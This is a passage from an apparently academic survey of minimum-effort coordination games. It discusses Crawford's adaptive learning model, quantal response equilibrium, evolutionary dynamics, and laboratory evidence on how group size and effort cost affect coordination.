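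That makes the test fragile, as Crawford acknowledges. If the rules allowed a few members of a large group to make less effort without changing the group's result, high effort would become evolutionarily stable, yet few analysts would expect people to behave very differently. The test also can't explain gradual effects of size or cost, because in a single group only the lowest effort passes, whether the group has three members or sixteen and whether c is 0.05 or 0.95.

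### From mutations to beliefs

Selection can explain why a decline in effort continues once low efforts have appeared, but it's harder to see why an intelligent, well-informed player would take the first step. A student who drops from 7 to 6 while everyone else stays at 7 loses ten cents and, unlike a mutant, chooses the change. Crawford answers that people choose their efforts but not the beliefs behind them. Two students who have watched the same results can disagree about what the group will do next, and each can choose sensibly given her own guess. These disagreements start the decline, as mutations do in the biological model.

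In Crawford's 1991 account of the large groups, a player's next effort most often equals the last minimum but is sometimes higher or lower. If L players are above the minimum and each has a small probability z of dropping below it in the next round, the minimum falls with probability 1 − (1 − z)ᴸ. With fourteen such players, that probability is 13 per cent if z is 1 per cent, 51 per cent if z is 5 per cent, and 77 per cent if z is 10 per cent. In treatment A, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 rounds when it could still fall, or 69 per cent, which corresponds to a z of about 8 per cent.

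Recovery is much harder because the minimum rises only if every player at the bottom moves up and nobody else drops to the old level. The minimum rose once in 102 rounds of treatments A and A′.

The changing pairs behaved differently because a player whose effort equalled the pair's minimum knew that she might have set it alone, and that a higher effort might have earned her more. Players at the minimum raised their effort by 1.1 on average in the next round, and players above it cut theirs by 1.0, so the two changes nearly cancelled. Animals that inherit their behaviour make no such inference, and Crawford points out that without it efforts would have tended to drift down in the pairs too.

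### The learning model

Crawford developed this sketch into a full statistical model in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, published in 1995. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, sets out a simplified version. In the first round, which he numbers 0, player i chooses the effort

xᵢ,₀ = α₀ + ζᵢ,₀

and in each later round t

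xᵢ,ₜ = αₜ + βₜ × yₜ₋₁ + (1 − βₜ) × xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + ζᵢ,ₜ

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ,ₜ | effort of player i in round t |
| yₜ₋₁ | lowest effort in the group in the previous round |
| α₀ | average effort in the first round |
| αₜ | any general tendency to move up or down in a later round, which fades to zero |
| βₜ | share of the way that players move towards the last minimum, above 0 and at most 1 |
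| ζᵢ,ₜ | player i's own shock, which is zero on average and independent of the other players' shocks |

The shocks represent differences in how players interpret the same events, and their variance measures the strategic uncertainty in a given round. Players make the best choice given their beliefs, so a shock is not a mistake in carrying out a decision, as an error can be in the logit explanation.

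Moving only part of the way towards the last minimum can be sensible as well, because the last result is only one piece of evidence. A player who thinks the minimum moves unpredictably from its last value will set β at 1. If she instead thinks each minimum is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution, she will weight all past rounds equally, so her β will shrink as rounds accumulate. The equation covers both cases and those in between.

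It also assumes that players ignore their own influence on the minimum, which is reasonable in a large group. Only 10 of the 70 rounds in treatment A had a single student choosing the minimum.

### How group size creates a downward drift

The shocks average zero, so they would roughly cancel if players followed the group's average effort. But players follow the minimum, and the lowest of several random draws is usually below average. How far below depends on the number of draws. For draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected lowest value m(n) is

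| Number of draws n | Expected lowest value m(n) |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 3 | −0.85 |
| 15 | −1.74 |
| 100 | −2.51 |

Suppose first efforts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. This is close to treatment A, where the 107 students initially chose 5.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Ignoring the limits at 1 and 7, the expected first minimum is 5 − 0.56 × 1.5, or about 4.2, for two players and 5 − 1.74 × 1.5, or about 2.4, for fifteen. The larger group therefore sees a much lower minimum after the first round, even though its members are no more pessimistic.

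If no new shocks arrive, players above the minimum move towards it without passing it, and those at the minimum stay there. The minimum therefore never changes, and everyone ends up at the level that the least confident player happened to choose first. The fifteen players would all converge on 2.4.

New shocks push the minimum lower. Some of the players approaching it will overshoot, and if even one does, all the others then move towards the new minimum. An upward shock to one player leaves the minimum where it was.

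To follow the drift, set β at 0.25 and αₜ at zero after the first round. Let the new shocks have a standard deviation of 1 in the second round and half the previous value in every round after that. The expected efforts are then:

| Round | Two players: average | Two players: lowest | Fifteen players: average | Fifteen players: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Second | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
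| Third | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Sixth | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| In the end | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The columns for two players only illustrate the arithmetic, because members of a real pair would take their own influence into account. A formula of Crawford's lies behind the numbers:

expected average effort in round t = α₀ + β × m(n) × (sum of the spreads in all earlier rounds)

The spread is the standard deviation of the players' efforts around their common average in a given round. The formula holds when β is constant, αₜ is zero and the shocks are normally distributed. Every round in which players still disagree adds another step down, and m(n) makes that step about three times as large in a group of fifteen as in a pair.

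Crawford compares the game to a faculty meeting that can't begin until everyone has arrived. All the members want it to start on time, but none wants to wait, so each tries to arrive just when the last colleague does. With many members, someone nearly always misjudges and comes late. The others aim for a later time at the next meeting, and someone again arrives later than that.

### Lock-in

The drift lasts only as long as players disagree. Once the shocks become negligible, everyone converges on the current minimum and stays there, which is called lock-in. Crawford proves that efforts converge to a single common level with probability 1 if the shock variances have a finite sum over all rounds. For example, if the variance in round t is proportional to 1/tᵏ, k must be greater than 1.

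A group can settle at any common effort level, and which one it reaches depends partly on chance. The model therefore gives a probability for each final effort level instead of a single prediction. A group that learns quickly can settle well above the lowest effort, and it then has no reason to move. In the logit equilibrium, by contrast, players' efforts stay permanently spread out. Crawford remarks that his learning process can settle on efforts far from those of the logit equilibrium.

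Group size matters in this model because the shocks fade. Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, shows that if the variance of the shocks instead stayed constant and very small, a group would eventually leave any effort level it had reached and, in the long run, spend nearly all its time at the lowest one. This would happen with three players as well as with fifteen, though the smaller group would take longer to get there. The difference that the experimenters saw after ten rounds would eventually vanish.

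This long-run result also conflicts with the logit model in the limit of small noise. With three players and an effort cost of 1/4, the critical product nc is 0.75, so the logit limit is the highest effort, while Crawford's long-run limit is the lowest.

### Fitting the model to the experiments

Crawford fitted the equations to the 1990 data and to a related experiment by the same team. In the related games, nine players earned more when the group's median effort was higher and when their own effort was close to it. A single player who deviates can't move the median, and upward and downward shocks balance, so m is zero and the model has no drift. In all twelve trials, the group settled on its first-round median.

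Crawford estimated α₀, β and the shock variances separately for each treatment, usually holding β constant over time. Since subjects could choose only whole numbers, he assumed they rounded a continuous effort to the nearest available level. The estimated variances started high and declined towards zero, as the lock-in explanation requires.

For the large groups in the minimum-effort game, the estimate of α₀ was 5.45 and that of β was 0.25. The sum of the spreads was hard to estimate, but Crawford thought it unlikely to be below 10. With fifteen players, the average effort should therefore end at or below

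5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 1.10

which is practically the lowest possible effort. If we keep these numbers and change only the group size to three, the result is about 3.3.

| Treatment | What happened | What the fitted model gives |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 14 to 16 players | all 9 trials headed for the lowest effort | strong downward drift; all 500 simulated groups ended at the lowest effort |
| Minimum, changing pairs | slow convergence with no clear trend in 2 trials | no drift from an average of 4.30; slow convergence because players saw only their own pair's result |
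| Median, 9 players | all 12 trials stayed at the first median | no drift; the first median accounts for 46 to 81 per cent of the variation in the last |

Crawford concludes from the simulations that the nine large groups may have made coordination look easier than it is, and that the twelve median trials probably exaggerated how strongly a group's history keeps its behavior from changing.

The good fit provides limited support for Crawford's model, because he estimated its parameters from the same choices that it then reproduced. He also estimated them separately for each treatment, which gave the model a lot of flexibility to match the data. This objection applies less to m(n), whose value comes from the structure of the game and, approximately, the normal distribution. Crawford estimated that differences in m changed the drift between treatments much more than differences in the fitted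 parameters did.

A rival learning model fit the behavior of the large groups less well. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev assumed that people repeat choices that have paid well, without working out which choice would have been best. Crawford reports that players who learn this way adjust about ten times too slowly in these games. Roth found that the model fit the large groups much better when players learned as if they had made the most successful choice in the population. The students apparently understood the payoff table well enough to see what they should have done.

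### Where effort cost comes in

Effort cost does not appear in Crawford's equations, because matching a known minimum is the best reply at any cost c between 0 and 1. In the logit equation, cost directly affects the incentive to raise effort, so a researcher who has estimated μ at one cost can calculate what should happen at another. Crawford's model gives no such forecast for a fixed group. A higher cost might make players start lower, which would reduce α₀, or reduce their efforts in later rounds, which would make αₜ negative, but the researcher has to measure these changes because they can't be derived from c.

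Even under Crawford's own assumptions, the cost of effort, c, should affect the choice of a player who is unsure what the minimum will be. The condition pⁿ⁻¹ > c implies that this player should aim above their median estimate of the minimum when c is low and below it when c is high. The fitted parameters can capture this caution, but they don't explain its size.

With changing pairs, the cost does determine which way the model drifts. A player who doesn't yet know her partner should choose the highest effort that a share c of the population reaches. When c = 1/2, that is the population's median effort, so Crawford treats the changing pairs as a median game and finds no drift. He gives the result only for the 1990 payoffs, but the same reasoning extends to other costs. At c = 1/4, players should choose the level that only the top quarter reach, which would pull efforts up. At c = 3/4, they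 should choose the level that three quarters reach, which would pull efforts down. The direction for pairs therefore changes at c = 1/2, or nc = 1, as in the logit model.

### Random evolution in a finite population

In Crawford's stability test, every common effort can resist a single mutant when players meet in pairs. The test doesn't determine which effort will be most common over a very long time, as mutants keep appearing and occasionally take over by chance. Li, Cong and Wang (2018) later added chance to the biological model in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* and calculated which effort would be most common when efforts range between 0 and 1.

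In their model, each of N individuals plays a two-player minimum-effort game with every other individual and adds up the payoffs. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population (a Moran process). The chance of reproducing is proportional to exp(s × total payoff), where s is the strength of selection. This is the logit formula with s in place of 1/μ, but it determines whose behaviour others copy rather than which effort a person chooses. With probability u, the offspring mutates to a random effort; otherwise it inherits its parent's effort.

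When selection is weak and the population large, the most common effort depends on the cost c and on the product Nu, which measures how many mutants appear in each generation. If mutation is rare, the highest effort is the most common when c is below 1/2, and the lowest when c is above 1/2. Once Nu passes a certain level, the most common effort becomes

1 − c + (1 − 2c)/(Nu)

At c = 1/4 this formula applies when Nu is greater than 2. It gives an effort of 0.80 at Nu = 10 and approaches 0.75 as mutation increases further. At c = 3/4 the corresponding efforts are 0.20 and 0.25. The limit is 1 − c because, when nearly everyone is a recent mutant, partners' efforts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the best reply to such a partner is 1 − c.

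Noise enters the model through mutation and weak selection. More mutation moves the most common effort away from the extremes. Stronger selection leaves the most common effort unchanged but makes it more common, so the population's average rises when c is below 1/2 and falls when c is above it. In simulations with 100 individuals, the average stayed near 0.5 whatever the value of c when selection was very weak, because payoffs then hardly affected who reproduced.

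Li and colleagues also divided the population into separate sets, whose members played only with one another. Successful sets attracted newcomers, and some individuals moved to another set at random. High effort could then prevail even when c was above 1/2, because hard-working individuals clustered together and mostly met their own kind. With little mutation and frequent random moves, this requires the number of sets to exceed

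(2c − 1) × Nv / [2(1 − c)]

where v is the probability of a random move. At c = 3/4, there must be more sets than Nv, the number of random movers per generation. Having more sets always raised effort, but a moderate rate of movement worked best. With too little movement individuals stayed stuck in their original sets, and with too much the clusters of hard workers broke up.

Li and colleagues cite the lower efforts of larger groups as an experimental finding that standard theory can't explain, but their model addresses only the effect of cost. Every game in the model has two players, however large the population. The population size N matters only through products such as Nu, so a larger population behaves like one with more mutation. At c = 1/2, the most common effort is 0.5 for any N. If sixteen individuals played together at that cost, the best reply to evenly spread efforts would be only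 about 0.045, because all fifteen others would have to reach the same level.

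## Does the prediction survive other payoffs, choices and kinds of error?

The threshold nc = 1 depends on the assumptions that each unit of effort costs the same, that players can choose any effort within a range, and that their errors are independent and equally large. When theorists have relaxed these assumptions one by one, larger groups and costlier effort have usually still made high effort harder to sustain, but the threshold often moves, and in one version it disappears.

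### A penalty for missing the group's result

Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, kept the logit rule and the continuous range of efforts but changed the cost. Players in Yi's game pay only for missing the group's result, and the penalty grows with the square of the miss:

payoff = A × (group result) − B × (group result − own effort)² + a constant

Yi proves that if each player gains when the whole group raises its effort by one unit, everyone chooses the highest effort as the noise shrinks to zero. This holds for any group size, and whether the group result is the median effort, the effort at some other rank or even the lowest effort.

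To see why, suppose a player considers going a small distance δ above the others' current level. In the original game with a = 1, this step costs cδ if somebody stays behind, and brings a net gain of (1 − c)δ if all the others come along. Both amounts shrink in proportion to δ, so a small step requires as much confidence as a large one. In Yi's game the step costs only Bδ² if somebody stays behind but still brings Aδ if everyone comes along. It pays if

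probability that all the others come along > Bδ/(A + Bδ)

In their median games, Van Huyck and his colleagues set A at $0.10 and B at $0.05. With these values, the required probability is 33 per cent for a step of one unit, 2.9 per cent for a step of 0.06, and close to zero for a tiny step.

The same contrast appears if we add up the logit equation over the whole range of efforts, as before. When the lowest effort counts, Yi's payoffs give

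f(top) − f(bottom) = (A/n − 2B × average overshoot)/μ

A player's overshoot is the amount by which their effort exceeds the lowest of the others' efforts, or zero if it doesn't. As the noise vanishes, efforts bunch together and the overshoot goes to zero, but A/n stays positive. In the original game, c is subtracted from 1/n, and c doesn't shrink however closely efforts bunch.

Yi's result is about vanishing noise, though, and group size still matters when the noise is larger. With A = $0.10 and B = $0.05, efforts are denser at the top of the range than at the bottom only if the average overshoot is below 1/n of an effort unit, which is half a unit in a pair and a fifteenth of a unit in a group of fifteen. Yi finds something similar for games in which payoffs depend on a middle-ranked effort. If the group grows fast enough while the noise shrinks, play ends at the lowest effort whenever that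 rank is below the median.

The experimental evidence on Yi's prediction is mixed. In the median games with this kind of penalty, players chose among seven effort levels, and groups stayed at their first median instead of rising to the highest effort. In 1996 van Huyck, Battalio and Frederick Rankin used the same penalty with 101 effort levels, making each step 0.06 times as large as in the earlier games. Half of their 36 groups reached or approached the highest effort, 16 stayed near where they had started, and two went to the lowest.

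For each treatment, Yi calculated how likely each of the others must be to move up one step before it pays to move up as well:

| Group | Effort that counts | Required probability | Groups that went to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 players | fourth-lowest | 0.7% | 6 of 8 |
| 7 players | fourth-lowest | 10.3% | 6 of 10 |
| 5 players | second-lowest | 20.9% | 4 of 8 |
| 7 players | second-lowest | 24.0% | 2 of 10 |

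Yi's reasoning implies this order. The required probability is 39.2 per cent for the earlier nine-player median game, and it would have been 17.2 per cent with 101 effort levels. But the number of groups is small, and none of them played a game in which payoffs depended on the lowest effort.

### A finite list of efforts

Players in the 1990 experiment also had only seven effort levels to choose from. Yi points out that with finitely many choices, every strict equilibrium is the limit of some logit equilibria as the noise vanishes. All seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same effort therefore remain possible limits.

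In the two-effort example, a high-effort equilibrium can survive even when the critical product nc is far above the threshold. With fifteen players and c = 1/2, nc is 7.5, yet a high-effort equilibrium exists as long as μ is below about 0.08. If the two efforts were only a hundredth of a unit apart, all gains and losses would be a hundred times smaller, so μ would have to be below about 0.0008. On a continuous range of efforts, no positive amount of noise is small enough to sustain high effort. Slipping to an effort very close to the common one barely lowers a player's payoff, and such slips are enough to start the decline.

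McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a way to pick one equilibrium of a finite game. Their method starts with so much noise that everyone chooses at random, which gives only one solution, and follows that solution as the noise gradually falls to zero. In almost all finite games, this path leads to a single equilibrium.

For a group of fifteen with the 1990 payoffs, the path leads to the lowest effort. If everyone picks at random from seven efforts, the chance that all fourteen others choose at least 2 is about 12 per cent, but it must exceed 50 per cent for a player to expect to earn more from choosing 2 than 1. Effort 1 is therefore the best choice, and as the noise falls people choose it more often, which gives everyone else more reason to do the same.

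However, the path's threshold generally differs from nc = 1. In the two-effort game, the path starts at p = 1/2 and leads to high effort only if c is below (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. For a pair, this limit is still 1/2, but for three players it is 1/4 instead of 1/3, and for five it is 1/16 instead of 1/5. Three players with c = 0.3 would therefore end up at low effort on this path, even though the potential favours high effort.

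*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium the path selects in coordination games with two players and two choices, but Yi notes that little is known about games in general. It is also unclear why real players should follow the path. It starts from random choice, which would give an average effort of 4, but the students in the 1990 study began with an average of 5.2. For the median games, Yi also started the calculation from the players' actual first choices, and the limits then matched the final outcome in every treatment. Starting there makes the logit model depend on a group's history, much as Crawford's model does.

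### Shaky hands and private information

In the logit model, players are less likely to make errors that would lower their payoffs more. Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998), in *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, assumed instead that each player chooses a target effort and a random error then makes the actual effort slightly higher or lower. Players know about these errors and choose the best target they can. An equilibrium of the original game is "noise-proof" if equilibria of the noisy game come arbitrarily close to it as the errors shrink.

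Suppose all n players aim at the same target and their errors are independent draws from one distribution. Each player then has a 1/n chance of ending up lowest, no matter how small the errors are. Raising one's target a little therefore brings an expected gain of 1/n per unit and costs c per unit, as in the logit model. The threshold is again nc = 1, even though this argument doesn't use the logit rule.

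Carlsson and Ganslandt let each increase in the minimum effort add less benefit than the last, so that players can settle somewhere inside the range. If the benefit is 2√e when the lowest effort is e, and c is 1/2, the best common effort is 4. With small independent errors, pairs would settle at 1 and groups of four at 0.25, where the marginal benefit of raising the minimum equals nc. In their 1997 working paper, Carlsson and Ganslandt show that only one equilibrium is noise-proof and that it maximises the potential.

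Anderson and his co-authors, among others, suggested that the noise might also represent uncertainty about other people's payoffs. In *Coordinating under incomplete information*, Asheim and Yoo (2007) found that this interpretation fails. Their players carry out their choices exactly, but each knows only their own benefit from the group's output, and the benefits are drawn independently. As the differences between players shrink, the range of equilibrium payoffs returns to that of the original game. The equilibria include everyone making no effort and an outcome very close to the best common effort.

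Suppose players are matched in pairs and the benefit is 2√e for half the population and 10 per cent more for the other half, with c = 1/2 as before. The less keen players would choose 4 if they expected their partner to match it. The keener players would prefer 4.84, but half of their potential partners stop at 4, so going higher would lower their expected payoff. In the best equilibrium both types therefore choose exactly 4. Differences in benefit, unlike a shaky hand, don't make anyone fall below 4 by accident, so nobody has a reason to aim lower.

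This is consistent with the earlier point that logit errors can stand for private tastes. Goeree and colleagues note that some quantal response equilibria are also equilibria of games with private information. In those games, the private disturbance affects each option separately, so a player may particularly like effort 2. In Asheim and Yoo's model, players can differ only in how much they value the group's output. Private information can therefore produce the threshold, but only if it makes some players prefer low effort even when they expect everyone else to choose high effort.

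*Coordinating with Incomplete Information* (Li, 2023) combines private information about costs with the stochastic potential. It suggests that private information lowers effort in the short run but has a negligible effect once players have converged on an equilibrium.

### Which errors make the theory testable

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response can fit any behaviour, but their proof depends on errors that favour one option over another. Goeree and colleagues show that such errors are easy to construct. For example, if two options are worth 1 and 2, a modeller can leave the better one undisturbed, add 2 to the apparent value of the worse one 90 per cent of the time, and subtract 18 from it the other 10 per cent. The errors average zero, yet the worse option looks better 90 per cent of the time. The same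 method could produce any other percentage.

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) accept that the theory needs restrictions to be testable, and they impose four directly on behaviour. Players choose every option with positive probability, and these probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. An option becomes more likely to be chosen when its own payoff rises, and options with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen than those with lower ones.

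In the two-effort game, the last condition rules out the same outcomes as the standard assumption about errors, and the range it rules out widens as groups grow. At c = 0.4, the share of high-effort choices can't fall between 40 and 50 per cent in a pair, between 50 and 63 per cent in a group of three, or between 50 and 94 per cent in a group of fifteen.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, devised a test that doesn't require a formula for the errors. It checks whether choices move in the same direction as expected payoffs across games. With two effort levels, if high effort has a larger expected payoff advantage in one treatment than in another, quantal response implies that players choose it at least as often in the treatment with the larger advantage.

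Such comparisons assume that the errors have the same distribution in every treatment. This may not hold when the treatments differ in group size, because people might concentrate more or less in a large group. If researchers estimated a separate μ for every group size, the logit model would predict much less about the effect of size.

### Shared errors

Asheim and Yoo point out that the models of Carlsson and Ganslandt and of Anderson and his co-authors both assume independent errors. The effect of group size depends heavily on this assumption. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of choosing low effort by mistake, but all players make the mistake at the same time, the chance that all the others choose high effort is 95 per cent in a group of any size.

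For a case in between, suppose that half of each player's 5 per cent risk comes from a shared cause. With probability 2.5 per cent, something makes everybody slip, perhaps a misleading piece of news. Otherwise each player slips independently with a probability of about 2.56 per cent, which brings the total to 5 per cent. The chance that all the others choose high effort is then 0.975 × 0.9744ⁿ⁻¹:

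| Group size n | Independent errors | Half of the risk shared | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

At c = 1/2, a player who can't foresee the slips should choose high effort in groups of up to 14 if errors are independent, and up to 26 if half of the risk is shared. If errors are fully shared, group size doesn't matter because everyone slips together. When they slip, the group still loses the benefit of high effort, but nobody's effort is wasted.

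Correlated information can also matter when players make no slips. Asheim and Yoo's negative result applies only when players' benefits are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover global games, a family of models introduced by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which players' private information is correlated.

### Unequal errors

Differences in error rates between players tend to make coordination harder. If fourteen other players each err 5 per cent of the time, the chance that they all choose high effort is 49 per cent. If thirteen of them never err and one errs 70 per cent of the time, the average error rate is still 5 per cent, but the chance falls to 30 per cent.

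Players may also misjudge one another's errors. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer studied logit players who differ in how precisely they respond to payoffs. In one version, everyone knows how precision varies across the population, and in the other, players systematically underestimate how precisely others respond. In a minimum-effort game, this underestimation would discourage high effort even if players rarely made errors.

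Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, analysed minimum-effort games with more than two players and unequal noise, which comes from limited experience. Members of a large population play in random groups of n, choosing between two effort levels, and newcomers gradually replace them. Each newcomer looks at the lowest effort in each of k past rounds and makes the best choice as if those rounds were typical. If exactly one of the k rounds failed, the newcomer puts the chance of success at (k − 1)/k, and gives up on high effort if this is below c. At c = 1/2, one failure is enough to deter only newcomers who look at a single round, but at c = 0.9 it deters anyone who looks at fewer than ten.

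Low effort can then spread like an infection. When low effort is rare, a newcomer's chance of seeing a failure is about (n − 1)k times the share of players who choose it. If only newcomers with one particular sample size k give up after a single failure, universal high effort is unstable when

(n − 1) × k × (share of newcomers with that sample size) > 1

Arigapudi and colleagues use n in their main proposition but n − 1 in a later remark. The latter is correct if newcomers look at the efforts of the other players in a round. At c = 1/2, high effort becomes unstable once the share of newcomers who rely on a single round exceeds 50 per cent in groups of three, 25 per cent in groups of five and 7 per cent in groups of fifteen. Low effort by everyone is stable at any group size and cost.

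Unequal experience can also keep a population permanently divided between high and low effort. Suppose that c is 1/2 and that 55 per cent of newcomers look at one round, while the rest look at enough rounds to know the true frequencies. In groups of three, low effort spreads only until 18 per cent of players choose it. The chance that both partners choose high effort is still 67 per cent, so the well-informed players stick with it. In groups of five, the well-informed players switch to low effort once the share choosing it passes 16 per cent. The poorly informed players raise the share above that level, and everyone ends up choosing low effort.

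In a second version, newcomers see the efforts of k individual players instead of the lowest effort of each round they observe. When c = 1/2 and one of the k efforts is low, a newcomer keeps choosing high effort in a pair only if k is at least 3, but in a group of fifteen only if k is at least 21, so experience that is enough for a pair can be too little for a large group.

These results concern small samples. Arigapudi and colleagues checked logit errors only in two-player coordination games. When everyone was equally noisy, a mixture of the two choices lasted only with enough noise that 27 per cent of players would mistakenly pick one option when nearly everyone else picked the other. When 55 per cent of players were moderately noisy and 45 per cent made almost no errors, a mixture lasted even though only 8 per cent of players would make that mistake.

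## Do effort cost and group size change behaviour as predicted?

The 1990 experiment largely did not test the effect of effort cost, because it compared c = 1/2 only with free effort. Goeree and Holt tested this effect with pairs who faced a cost of either 1/4 or 3/4. The critical product nc is 0.5 at the lower cost and 1.5 at the higher one, but the best reply is the same at both. A theory in which players move towards the best reply to the last round therefore predicts no difference.

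### Pairs at two costs

Each of the six sessions had ten economics undergraduates from the University of Virginia, with three sessions at each effort cost. In each of ten rounds, every student was paired with a random partner and chose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions. A student earned the lower of the two efforts in cents, minus c times her own effort, and then learned what her partner had chosen. Goeree and Holt picked this range to avoid numbers such as 50 and 100, which might have seemed like obvious choices to everyone.

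Cost made no clear difference at first. First-round choices in both treatments were so scattered that they were statistically indistinguishable from random picks. Choices in the two treatments had diverged by the fifth round, and in the last three rounds every low-cost choice was above the midpoint of 140, while almost every high-cost choice was below it. These students seem to have learned from experience to respond to cost. But experience isn't always necessary, since in games that Goeree and Holt published in 2001, people who played only once chose higher efforts when effort cost less.

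These are the average efforts in the last three rounds, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Effort cost c | First session | Second session | Third session | All three | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151 (10) | 166 (5) | 159 (12) | 159 (11) | 154 (12) |
| 3/4 | 131 (11) | 112 (5) | 135 (11) | 126 (14) | 126 (12) |

All three low-cost sessions ended above all three high-cost ones. If cost had no effect, this ranking would occur by chance one time in 20, which is the strongest evidence a test can give using only the ranking of these six sessions.

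For the logit column, Goeree and Holt estimated a single noise parameter from the last three rounds of all six sessions, μ = 7.4 cents with a standard error of 0.5. Dividing this by the 60-cent range of efforts gives about 0.12, which is between the values of 0.05 and 0.2 used in the earlier examples.

The close match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because μ was estimated from the same choices. But a single μ had to fit both treatments. In the logit model, the predicted efforts of pairs at c = 1/4 and c = 3/4 are mirror images around 140, so any μ that gives an average of 154 for the first must give 126 for the second. The model also came close to matching the spread of efforts.

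The model predicts single sessions much less accurately. If ten students each drew an effort from the predicted distribution and repeated it for three rounds, the session average would typically differ from the predicted 126 by about 4. In the second high-cost session, it differed by 14. Students in that session had already chosen lower efforts in the first three rounds, and Goeree and Holt presume that this made them more pessimistic, an effect that the logit equilibrium does not include.

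They also ran two sessions of twenty rounds to check whether the averages would eventually reach the limits of the range. The averages stopped moving after six or seven rounds and stayed well inside those limits. This fits the logit model's assumption that some noise persists.

### The same noise parameter in other games

A harder test was to keep μ at 7.4 and predict behaviour in six new sessions with groups of three, formed at random in every round. In two sessions, each player received the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort, as before. In the other four, the median effort replaced the lowest.

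| Effort that counts | Effort cost c | Logit prediction | Average in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1/10 | 154 | stuck at the limit of 170 |
| Lowest | 1/2 | 129 | close to the prediction |
| Median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 (two sessions) |
| Median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

In the median game, a slightly higher effort helps a player only if one of the others is above her and the other below. The probability of this is 2F(1 − F), which is at most 1/2. At c = 0.6, extra effort therefore loses money on average, whatever the others do, and the model predicts efforts above 110 only because players make errors. At c = 0.4, the model predicts that choices will cluster near both ends of the range. About two thirds of the observed choices (35 of 54) were within 10 of one end.

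Groups in the older median games had stayed where they started, but those players paid only for missing the median, not for effort itself.

Effort responded to cost in the predicted direction, but in two of the six sessions it ended 16 or 17 away from the predicted average, about twice the predicted standard deviation of individual choices. In both, effort ended at or near a limit of the allowed range, so these players made fewer errors than μ = 7.4 implies. In the low-cost minimum-effort session, errors disappeared after the seventh round. Goeree and Holt call this lock-in, which Crawford's model predicts and a constant μ rules out. But it happened in only one session of twelve people.

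### Five costs in groups of four

In *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, Myung and Romero (2013) varied the cost much more widely. Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in groups of four that stayed together for fifteen rounds. They then joined a new group with a randomly chosen cost, and did this five times in all. Players chose efforts from 1 to 7 and saw only their group's lowest effort after each round.

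| Effort cost c | Critical product nc | Average effort, last five rounds | The same, last three of the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.92 | 4.49 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.46 | 3.51 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Average effort again fell as effort cost rose, but the decline wasn't centred on the threshold of nc = 1, which corresponds to a cost of 0.25 with four players. Effort hardly fell between costs of 0.05 and 0.5, then collapsed between 0.5 and 0.9, where nc was already far above 1. Noise should smooth the decline around the threshold, but it shouldn't shift it this far. At the noise levels used in the earlier examples, the continuous logit model predicts most of the decline between 0.05 and 0.5.

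Fixed groups and the small number of effort levels probably explain part of the discrepancy. With only seven levels, a group can stay at a high one even when the potential favours the lowest, and members who stay together can try to lead one another upwards. In the last five rounds at the two lower costs, 86 or 87 per cent of players were making the best reply to their group, yet efforts across all players with the same cost still had a standard deviation of about 2.5. Myung and Romero read this spread as a lack of convergence, but the high rate of best replies suggests that most groups had settled, some near the highest effort and others near the lowest.

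The significance tests need some caution because they treat the 60 observations for each cost as independent, when these came from 15 groups whose members all reacted to the same minimum. The collapse at high cost is too large for this to matter. The smaller drop from 4.92 to 4.46 was not significant even with all 60 observations treated as independent, although the drop among players in their last three groups was (p = 0.045).

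Myung and Romero also found that a higher effort cost can make people better off. If everyone had chosen 1, each player would have earned 6,000 units of the experiment's currency per round at c = 0.95 and 5,960 at c = 0.99. In the first five rounds, players actually earned 5,031 at c = 0.95 and 5,261 at c = 0.99, because they wasted less effort on failed attempts to coordinate when the cost was higher. This difference in earnings was significant only for players in their last three groups. The result fits the basic idea of quantal response.

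Other teams changed the benefit rather than the cost. Devetag and Ortmann report that Jordi Brandts and David Cooper raised the payoff when everyone chose the highest of five effort levels but kept the payoff for the lowest effort constant. This amounts to lowering c, and groups then succeeded more often.

### Group size or the critical product?

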